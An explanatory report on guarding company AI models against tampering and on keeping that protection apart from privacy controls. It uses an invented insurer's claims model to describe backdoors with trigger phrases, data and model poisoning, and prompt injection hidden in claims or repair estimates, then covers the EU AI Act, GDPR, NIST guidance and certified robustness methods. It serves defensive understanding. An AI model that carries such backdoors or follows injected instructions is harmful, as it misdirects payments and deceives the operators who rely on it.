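# Protecting corporate AI models from tampering and attack, and keeping that protection separate from privacy controls

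## What model integrity means in a company, and how it differs from privacy

Model integrity means that nobody has changed an AI model, or the way it behaves, without authorisation. Companies care about it because they act on what their models produce. If someone alters a model that decides which invoices to pay, the company may pay the wrong ones for months before noticing, because an altered model can behave normally on nearly everything it receives. Protecting a model from such changes is part of information security, which guards systems and data against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. Privacy is a separate concern, about what happens to people when an organisation collects and uses data about them. The two often overlap in AI because models learn from data, much of which describes people.

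A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes them as parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. A large language model, which reads and produces text, has billions of weights, and engineers save them to disk in a file called a checkpoint. Their number makes tampering hard to see. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that a model's knowledge is spread across countless weighted connections. Nobody can tell by reading the checkpoint whether someone has added a rule, whereas a reviewer of ordinary software can find the line of code that approves a payment.

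### An insurer and its claims model

Suppose an insurer wants to sort the claims it receives each day. It downloads an open-weight language model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and modify. The model can already read and write, but it has no information about the insurer's categories, so engineers fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples from one task. Here the examples are 200,000 past claims, each labeled with the claims handler's decision. The finished model sorts each new claim into one of three queues: pay at once, ask for more documents, or refer to the fraud team. The engineers save the new weights, load them onto rented servers and connect the model to the claims inbox.

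The case is invented but ordinary. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), voluntary technical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes insurance companies that use AI to determine risk and premiums among its examples. It lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data as components to secure, so an attacker might change more than the weights. The profile was still a draft in November 2026, when NIST's project page, which now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as reviewing comments.

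### Who could alter what

Different people have a chance to interfere with a model at each step from download to live use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on training from attacks on the deployed model. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker controls: some of the training data, its labels, the weights, the source code, the inputs, or outside documents the model reads. Far more people can send queries to the model than can write to the insurer's disks, though an attacker who can only send queries has fewer options.

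The developer of the downloaded checkpoint could have altered it, and so could anyone who re-uploaded a copy or broke into the sharing platform. The people who supplied the training data can also affect the model. They often supply it unknowingly, because developers collect much of it from the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys a lapsed address controls the content there, according to guidance on data for AI from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and partner agencies. Attackers can plant harmful examples in training data, which is called data poisoning, or change the weights directly, which is called model poisoning. Either can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoored claims model might sort every claim correctly except those that mention a certain garage,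 which it would send for immediate payment. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance issued in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, warns that attackers also add malicious code to packaged model files, and that the code runs when a user loads them.

Fine-tuning gives insiders a way to tamper with the model. The claims handlers who labelled the examples could have mislabelled some on purpose, as could an outside labelling firm or an engineer who prepared the dataset. NSA and its partners tell organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives, because a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate that logic. Claimants also contributed to the dataset, since they wrote the claims. They cannot choose the labels, but Vassilev and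 colleagues describe clean-label poisoning, an attack that works without control of the labels. Vassilev and colleagues also count the training code as a target, including third-party libraries, which the insurer's engineers did not write and may never have read.

Once training ends, the new checkpoint sits in storage, where an administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, could replace it with another without any skill in machine learning. The same person could edit the files around the weights, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application puts in front of every claim. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since someone recorded the code, but not whether the file was sound to begin with. A checkpoint that already contained a backdoor when the insurer downloaded it would pass the check.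 NCSC-NZ makes the same point about data, noting that a check against the source misses any change made before publication.

A server copies the weights into memory to run the model, and checking the hash of the file on disk doesn't detect changes to that copy. Someone who controls the machine's operating system, drivers or firmware could alter it. On rented hardware, other customers may be running programs on the same machine, and NCSC-NZ names resources shared with other tenants as a source of vulnerabilities. A technique called Rowhammer needs only an unprivileged program on that machine. The program accesses memory in a pattern that disturbs neighbouring cells. Vassilev and colleagues define Rowhammer as a way to infer secrets held in memory, but the same disturbance can also flip stored bits, including those of a weight.

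Once claims arrive, an attacker needs no access to the insurer's systems beyond the claims form. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A claimant might reword the account of an accident, or adjust a photograph, until the model stops referring the claim to the fraud team. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. This is possible because the insurer's instructions and the claimant's words reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types commands into a website's form and the website's database runs them. The hidden instructions could also be in a document from someone else, such as a garage's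 repair estimate. If the insurer later lets the model look up documents and issue payments, anyone who can edit those documents may be able to influence the payments.

For a backdoor to work, someone usually has to plant the behaviour during training and someone has to submit a claim that contains the trigger. Writing about predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. The insurer therefore has two places to catch a backdoor, which helps because the weights reveal so little.

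### What an attack breaks

Security specialists traditionally sort failures by which of three properties they break. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, so a rival who copies the insurer's weights breaks it. Integrity means that only authorised people can change information, so an administrator who swaps the checkpoint breaks it. Availability means that authorised users can reach a system when they need it. An attacker can break it by sending claims built to consume as much computation as possible, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack.

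Researchers who study attacks on AI use "integrity" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any attack that forces a system to produce outputs that suit the attacker, which includes evasion. But evasion doesn't change the model's weights. A line of hidden text can make the insurer's model send a fraudulent claim for payment, even though it is exactly the model the insurer approved. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would expose a swapped checkpoint but not this attack. It therefore helps to use a separate word, robustness, for how far a model keeps behaving correctly when an accident or an attacker disturbs its inputs or training data.

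"Privacy" also has a wider meaning in this field. Vassilev and colleagues note that other researchers use it for attacks that extract a model's weights or architecture, as well as attacks that expose the people in its training data. In traditional cybersecurity, stolen weights would count as a breach of confidentiality. That usage is clearer for a company, because a thief can copy a model without learning anything about any person.

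### Why accidents and attacks need different tests

A model can also go wrong without an attacker. Tired handlers mislabel claims. A software update switches vehicle mileage from miles to kilometres, and the model, which learned from miles, starts to misjudge old cars. NSA and its partners give a change of units like this as an example of data drift, in which incoming data gradually or suddenly stops resembling the training data. NCSC-NZ matches the risks it covers to the NIST taxonomy of attacks where it can, but it gives low-quality data no match because it is "not an intentional attack".

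The difference matters when the insurer designs its tests. Accidental errors fall on claims roughly at random, so the insurer can estimate their frequency by running the model on a random sample of past claims kept out of training and counting the mistakes. This method can miss an attack, because an attacker chooses which claims to target. If a trigger phrase appears by chance in one claim in a million, a random test set of 10,000 claims has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. The insurer could measure excellent accuracy while every claim with the phrase goes straight to payment.

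A test for attacks must look for the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason to study white-box attacks, in which the tester has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In an adaptive attack, the tester also knows the defence. If the insurer installs a filter that blocks known injected instructions, and its testers try only instructions from the same list, they learn very little about what could get past the filter when a fraudster has studied it.

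Working out afterwards which kind of failure occurred is harder. NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change probably means drift and abrupt change probably means an attack. That is reasonable for a first look at a monitoring chart, but the mileage error would appear overnight, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses it. Megas and colleagues observe that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems. An insurer that discovers a run of wrongly paid claims may have to investigate accident and attack as possible causes at the same time.

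### Where privacy differs, and where it overlaps

NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* describes the two as "independent and separate disciplines" whose objectives partly overlap. Cybersecurity programmes protect information and systems from unauthorised activity. Privacy programmes manage the risks that data processing creates for individuals, from collection to disposal. A privacy failure can occur without any unauthorised activity, in a system that runs exactly as its owner intended. Naomi Lefkovitz of NIST, quoted in the security vendor Tripwire's *The Case for Privacy Risk Management*, gives the example of smart electricity meters, whose readings reveal what people do inside their homes even if the electricity company stores them securely.

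In slides on its Privacy Framework, NIST (2020) drew cybersecurity risks and privacy risks as overlapping areas, with "cyber security-related privacy events" in the overlap. The insurer could face a cybersecurity risk alone, a privacy risk alone, or an event that involves both.

| Case | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier hides a backdoor in a model that prices repairs from lists of car parts and learned from no personal data | Security only | Someone altered the model without authorisation, and no data about people is involved |
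| Staff with proper access use claimants' letters to train a marketing model, a purpose the insurer never disclosed | Privacy only | Nobody broke in or altered anything; the problem is the use itself |
| An outsider queries the claims model until it reproduces a claimant's medical details from the training data | Security and privacy | The outsider obtains confidential information, and the information describes a person |

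The theft of medical details does not affect model integrity, because the weights are unchanged and every hash still matches. It is a failure of confidentiality. NCSC-NZ treats the extraction of training data as both a privacy and a confidentiality concern, even when the model can no longer access the original records. Proving that the deployed model is the approved one would not prevent this extraction.

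The backdoor case is purely a security matter only because the model handles car parts. The same backdoor in the claims model might cause it to reject a person's genuine claim. A NIST bulletin on the framework (2020) lists economic loss among the problems that people may suffer from data processing, along with stigma, discrimination and physical harm. Whether an attack is purely a security matter therefore depends on both what the model learned from and what it processes in use.

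### Four meanings of "independent"

Calling a security safeguard independent of privacy controls can mean any of four things, and a company may have some of them without the rest.

They may mean that the safeguards address different harms. A checkpoint's signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who issued the file and whether it has changed since. Checking it protects the insurer from running a model it did not approve, while limiting how long the insurer keeps claimants' letters protects the claimants. This meaning has the strongest support, because NIST points out that privacy risks can arise with no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, as in the marketing case. Managing cybersecurity risk alone cannot remove those risks.

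Or they may mean legal duties. The insurer could follow every rule on securing its systems and still break its duties to claimants by using their letters for marketing, although some laws impose both kinds of duty.

An engineer is more likely to mean that the mechanisms are separate, so that the insurer could switch one off and the other would still work. A signature check passes this test, since it works the same way whatever the file contains and whether or not the training data was personal. Other measures fail it because they serve both purposes. Access control protects the fine-tuning data from intruders and claimants' medical histories from curious staff, and NIST gives control of access to data as an example of security work that also reduces privacy risk. NSA and its partners list differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change an algorithm's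 output, among their practices for securing data.

Finally, model integrity and privacy may have different owners. According to *Agency IT Authorities OMB Guidance*, a handbook for US federal technology officials, a circular from the Office of Management and Budget sets requirements for separate security and privacy programmes and obliges agencies to coordinate the controls of both. At the insurer, a security team might own the signature checks and a privacy office the retention schedule.

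Model protection and privacy controls can be independent in any of these senses and still affect each other a great deal. NCSC-NZ recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs to detect evasion, prompt injection and signs of a backdoor. For the insurer, this can produce a log full of injuries, addresses and bank details, and Tripwire notes that persistent security monitoring can reveal things about people that have nothing to do with security. If the privacy office responds by deleting the log after a day, the security team may have no record of the claim that carried the hidden instructions, even though nobody has touched the model or the team's tools.

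## What laws and standards require, and where they separate the two

European law covers model security and data protection in separate statutes. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems largely according to their purpose, including systems that process no data about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates the use of personal data (information that relates to an identifiable person), whether or not AI is involved. US guidance and the private standards that companies put in their contracts separate the two in much the same way, though some security duties fall under both.

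### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are high-risk because their purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and running water and electricity networks. The provider must make sure the system complies. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a company that builds a system for its own use is also a provider. A company that only uses another firm's system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring how the system runs.

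The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. Article 15(4) deals with errors and faults, for which it suggests backup and fail-safe plans. Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement covers both model integrity and robustness against attackers.

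Article 15(5) also lists AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. For example, filtering the training data might prevent some poisoning, but the provider would also need a way to detect a backdoor that got through and a clean checkpoint to restore.

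The wording leaves some doubt about which attacks it covers. Prompt injection is not on the list, but it fits the general duty because an outsider uses it to change a system's outputs. Insiders are harder to describe as an "unauthorised third party". A claims handler who deliberately mislabels training examples, for instance, works for the insurer and has permission to label claims. But the list includes data poisoning without limiting who does it, so a provider that ignored its own staff would be relying on a narrow reading.

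The Act also sets no maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect). It requires measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider whose filter stops 95 out of 100 known injections can't tell from Article 15 whether that is enough.

### Article 55 and the developers of large models

The Act places a separate security duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Article 55 applies to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital, part of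 the explanatory text before the articles, mentions leaks, theft and unauthorised release, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

If the developer of the insurer's open-weight model falls under Article 55, the developer must protect the weights from tampering before publication, but it has no duty to protect the downloaded copy on the insurer's disks.

Fine-tuning could in principle make the insurer a provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The insurer's fine-tuning uses far less than that. If its 200,000 claims average 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the original model was trained on 10 trillion, one pass through the claims takes about a fifty-thousandth of the original computation.

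### When the duties start

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but Article 15 does not apply yet. It was originally due to cover Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because, according to its preamble, late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

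If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, Article 15 applies to it only after a significant change to the system's design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launched an Annex III system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15, even though an attacker can poison an old system as easily as a new one. Companies and regulators will probably argue over whether retraining on new data is a significant change.

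The amendment also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This helps firms that sell AI software, but not companies that build a model purely for their own use, because they put no product on the market.

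### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

Providers will look to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) for a more exact idea of what is "appropriate". It is a draft from the European Committee for Standardization, intended to support Article 15(5). For each problem in the Act's list, it sets out measures under the Act's five headings, from prevention to control. It also fills some gaps in the list by defining two forms of prompt injection, in which the attacker either types instructions directly or hides them in documents or web pages, and by including a clause on threats to generative models.

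Its testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria and how much testers should assume the attacker knows.

CEN limits the draft to risks specific to AI. Ordinary cybersecurity standards cover passwords, networks and servers, and the draft does not replace rules on data governance or fundamental rights. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. A provider that conforms to the finished standard will have evidence that it took care, but an attack could still succeed.

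The text may still change. The committee submitted it for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the standards catalogue. In Lithuania, CEN's national member took comments from 15 May to 14 July. A formal vote is to follow, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Even after publication, a provider that follows the standard will gain a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

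### Security duties in the GDPR

The GDPR is a data protection law, but it also requires security. Article 5(1)(f), headed "integrity and confidentiality", requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss, destruction or damage. Article 32 requires them to choose measures that suit the risk. These may include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, regular tests of whether the measures work, and the ability to ensure the continuing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of the systems that process the data.

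Article 25 of the GDPR is mainly a privacy rule. It requires organisations to build data protection into a system from the design stage and, by default, to process only the personal data that each purpose needs. That limit covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. None of this directly protects a model from tampering, although an organisation that holds less data has less to lose in a breach.

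The GDPR's security duties apply only to personal data. A water company might use a model to control its pumps from pressure readings. If the model is a safety component of the water supply, it is a high-risk system under Annex III of the AI Act, and Article 15 will require the company to protect it from poisoning. The GDPR imposes no security duty here, because pressure readings are not personal data. A small shop that keeps its customers' addresses in a spreadsheet must secure the spreadsheet under the GDPR, but the AI Act does not apply.

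Even where both laws apply, they measure risk differently. Under Article 32 of the GDPR, risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm to people's rights and freedoms would be, and a company's own losses do not count. An attack that costs an insurer ten million euros but affects no claimant would matter very little under Article 32.

A model may memorise parts of its training data, so its weights may contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. If the insurer's checkpoint is not anonymous by that test, it is personal data too, and Article 32 covers it as well as the claims used to train it.

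### How the two laws fit together

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, data protection law continues to apply to any personal data that a company processes in connection with the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR. A provider therefore cannot defend careless handling of claimants' letters by saying it needed them to meet Article 15. Even full compliance with the GDPR does not show that a model can resist evasion.

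The clause, as the European Union amended it in 2026, makes two exceptions. One concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for developing and testing AI. The other is a new Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive data, such as health records, in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. Article 4a's conditions combine security with privacy. The company must control and document access, use pseudonyms, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Deletion protects the people in the dataset, but it could also remove evidence if someone later suspected poisoning.

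The AI Act and the GDPR also overlap, most clearly on the "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. According to CEN, these include model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Copying a model that prices car parts harms only its owner, but membership inference against a model trained on cancer patients' records could reveal that a particular person had cancer. Blocking membership inference in that case serves both security under the AI Act and privacy under the GDPR.

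The GDPR is a privacy law, but its Article 32 also covers security, including the integrity and resilience of systems that process personal data. An attacker who alters a model so that it wrongly marks people as fraudsters has damaged the integrity of such a system. The company may then have broken the GDPR through weak model security, even if no data leaked.

NIST draws cybersecurity risks and privacy risks as two overlapping circles. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act applies across the cybersecurity circle, but only for high-risk systems. Article 32 of the GDPR applies where the circles overlap. Most of Article 25 of the GDPR deals with privacy risks outside the overlap, because a company can store data securely and still collect far too much of it.

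### What the NIST profile asks for

The US counterpart to the European draft standard is NIST's voluntary Cyber AI Profile. Megas and colleagues built it on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. They rate the priority of each outcome as 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each of three settings: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

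For a company that wants to protect its own models, some of the draft's high priorities are familiar, such as giving AI systems their own traceable identities and only the permissions their tasks require. Protecting stored data is also a high priority because corrupted data produces a bad model, although Megas and colleagues note that the remedies are the same encryption and backups that protect other software. Protecting data in use is a high priority as well. An ordinary database query returns exactly the fields a programmer specified, but it is harder to control what an AI search by meaning returns. The draft advises treating a model as just as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can access while running.

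The profile is limited to cybersecurity and addresses privacy mostly in passing. One outcome is that organisations understand their legal obligations, including those on privacy and civil liberties. Megas and colleagues rank it lower for securing AI systems (priority 3) than for using AI in defence (priority 1), where they want tools to handle logs and sensitive data in line with privacy duties. The difference makes sense because a defensive tool may read every employee's messages when looking for an attack. The draft also notes in several places that a leak of training data can become a privacy problem.

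The draft describes setting these priorities as "a subjective exercise" based on field observations and specialist knowledge, and it tells organisations to adjust them to their own needs. A priority of 1 therefore means that experts consider an outcome urgent, not that anyone has measured how many attacks it prevents.

NIST planned to publish the next draft of its Cyber AI Profile during 2026 but had not done so by mid-November. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a January meeting asked for consistent terms and guidance for specific risks, and asked how to keep the profile stable over time. NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May. A company that adopts the December 2025 draft now should expect to revise its work.

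### ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports

Many companies first face these questions when a customer asks for a certificate as part of a contract. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, choose controls to address them, and explain which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it has left out. ISO/IEC 27701 is a similar standard for privacy. It covers the duties of organisations that decide how to use personal data and of those that process it for others.

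The 2019 edition of 27701, the privacy standard, was an extension of 27001, the security standard, so a company needed 27001 before it could add 27701. The 2025 edition stands alone, and a company can now gain a privacy certificate without a 27001 certificate. The two standards still overlap, since the 27001 annex has controls on protecting personal information, deleting information and masking data, and 27701 includes security measures for personal data.

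Neither certificate covers AI in much depth. The ISO 27001 controls on access, change management and suppliers can help protect a checkpoint, but no control in the standard deals specifically with poisoned training data or adversarial examples, so an insurer could be certified without ever having tested its claims model for a backdoor.

In the United States, customers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The confidentiality criteria apply to any information the company has promised to protect, which could include a model's weights, while the privacy criteria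 apply only to personal information, from collection to disposal. A supplier can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover privacy, so buyers need to check which categories are included.

Processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, seems to be the relevant category for a model that someone has altered. Whether the audit would catch a backdoor depends on the controls that the company chose. If one control requires two people to approve each new checkpoint, the accountant will look for both approvals, which can be present even if the checkpoint is poisoned.

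A SOC 2 report contains more evidence than a list of duties. For a Type 1 report, an accountant assesses whether the company had designed suitable controls as of a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether those controls operated over a period, often three months to a year. Those tests are good evidence that staff followed a procedure but weak evidence that the procedure stops attacks, since the accountant does not normally try to poison the model or get an adversarial claim past it.

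### The insurer under both regimes

The insurer's claims model is probably not high-risk. For insurance, Annex III covers only AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing in relation to individuals in life and health insurance. The claims model decides which queue a claim joins after a customer has bought cover. The fraud queue does not bring the model under Annex III's law enforcement category, because a private insurer that looks for false claims is not a law enforcement body. Article 15 would therefore not apply to the model, even after December 2027.

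The GDPR applies in full because claims contain names, addresses and often details of injuries, and health information gets extra protection. The insurer must secure the claims inbox, the 200,000 training examples and the system that runs the model, and it should collect and keep no more than it needs. If an intruder swaps the checkpoint for one that sends every claim from a certain district to the fraud team, honest claimants wait months for their money, and the insurer may be held responsible for poor security under Article 32. If the intruder's checkpoint instead causes the insurer to overpay a dishonest garage, the insurer bears most of the loss, and the GDPR applies much less clearly.

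The insurer's obligations change if it reuses the model to set health insurance premiums, which is an Annex III purpose. The insurer would be the system's provider because it built the system and put it into service. From December 2027 it would have to meet Article 15, subject to the concession for older systems, and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The European Union's amendments let the insurer reuse or refer to relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment in that fundamental rights assessment. The insurer would generally answer to its financial supervisor under the AI Act and to a data protection authority under the GDPR.

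The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. An insurer that downloaded an open-weight general-purpose model from a website may have no agreement with its developer.

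The difference between the regimes is clearer when the training data isn't personal. If the insurer trained its pricing model on properly anonymised statistics about illness and treatment costs, the GDPR would not cover that dataset, but Article 15 of the AI Act would still require protection against poisoning. GDPR duties would return once the first applicant entered personal data in a form.

| The insurer's system | Personal data | GDPR Article 32 | AI Act Article 15 |
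|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts claims into queues | In training and in use | Applies | Does not apply, because Annex III does not list this purpose |
| Prices repairs from lists of car parts | None | Does not apply | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| Prices health insurance, after training on anonymised statistics | In use only | Applies to applicants' data | Applies from December 2027 to the whole system, including its training data |

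Neither article covers the car-parts model, but an insurer in the EU must still protect it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to protect their computer systems and data, test their defences and manage the risks from technology suppliers. These duties apply whether or not a system handles personal data, and regardless of its risk class under the AI Act. A backdoor in the parts model is the kind of failure the law addresses, although it doesn't list AI-specific attacks as Article 15(5) does.

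## What can be proved about robustness, and what privacy mathematics adds

Article 15 of the AI Act gives no figure for robustness, and tests against known attacks show only that those attacks failed. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each proof holds only under conditions, such as a limit on how far an attacker can change an input or how many training records the attacker controls. Several of these proofs use differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect the privacy of people in a dataset. Other proofs show that no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

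### Evasion as a search for the worst case

A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. The loss on a fraudulent claim is low if the insurer's model gives the claim a 90 per cent probability of belonging in the fraud queue, and high if it gives 5 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the examples.

An attacker who attempts evasion leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximisation problem. Let x be the input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change Δ that gives

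max L(θ, x + Δ, y), over all changes Δ no larger than r.

The limit r stands for how much the attacker can change an input without anyone noticing. For a photograph, it might allow each pixel to become a few shades lighter or darker.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training process. The developer looks for the weights that make the average worst case as small as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + Δ, y) ].

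In each training step, an algorithm first alters a batch of examples by repeatedly moving them in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulling them back whenever they pass the limit r. The developer then updates the weights using the altered examples and their original, correct labels.

If the worst-case loss for an input is close to zero, no permitted change to that input can fool the model. But a search for the worst case might miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached similar losses every time. They conjectured that other attacks that follow the slope of the loss would not do much better. This is good evidence that the search comes close to the worst case, but a better search could still find a change that fools the model.

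The formula also requires a way to measure the size of a change. This is easy for photographs, because a program can subtract one set of pixel values from another, but much harder for text. A claimant can rewrite an entire account of an accident without changing its meaning, or reverse the meaning by adding the word "not". Prompt injection fits the formula poorly because the attacker may add whole paragraphs.

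### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a proof of robustness instead of a conjecture. It runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The random noise is much larger than the attacker's change and masks it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Suppose the insurer has a second model that labels photographs of damaged cars as genuine or suspicious. To smooth it, the insurer would:

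1. Make many copies of a photograph and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the model gives the winning label on noisy copies.

With two labels, the smoothed model's answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

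R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues measure a change by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On their scale, a change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white or shift 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255.

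The proof works for any model. When an attacker changes the photograph, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues identified the model that the move would affect most and showed that even this model keeps its answer within R. They also proved that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

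Certificates take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph for each certificate, which took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. They accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. More noise extends the radius but hides details that the model needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their model for radius 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49 per cent of test images, compared with 12 per cent for radius 3.0.

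The certificate means that the label stays the same when the photograph changes slightly, not that the label is correct. An attacker can also push the vote close to even, so that the smoothed model abstains. The insurer could have staff review those photographs, but a determined fraudster could then create a lot of work for them.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

The first version of randomized smoothing with a proof was called PixelDP because its inventors used results from differential privacy (DP). Differential privacy usually applies to training, where noise hides the effect of a single record.

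Let M be a training algorithm that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

One possible result is that the trained model sends a particular claim to the fraud team. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, changing one training record can raise the probability of that result by at most about 10.5 per cent of its previous value, because e^ε is about 1.105. This protects claimants because someone who studies the model cannot tell with much confidence whether a given claim was in the training data. A larger ε gives weaker protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit.

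The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps how far each example can move the weights in one step and then adds random noise to the update. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) describe it in *SoK*, a survey of how machine learning defences interact.

Nothing in the definition requires the record to describe an honest person. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit what an attacker can achieve with poisoned records. Suppose the attacker changes k records. The insurer can imagine the changes happening one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from the clean D₀ to the poisoned Dₖ. Each link changes one record, so the definition applies to it. With δ = 0, each link multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^ε, and k links multiply it by at most e^ε · e^ε · … = e^(kε):

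P[M(Dₖ) is in S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D₀) is in S].

The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, as long as the attacker cannot predict the random numbers. Ma and colleagues also used it to derive a lower limit on how many records an attacker must poison. If an attacker measures failure with a score, such as the distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants, halving the average score at ε = 0.1 requires changing at least seven records.

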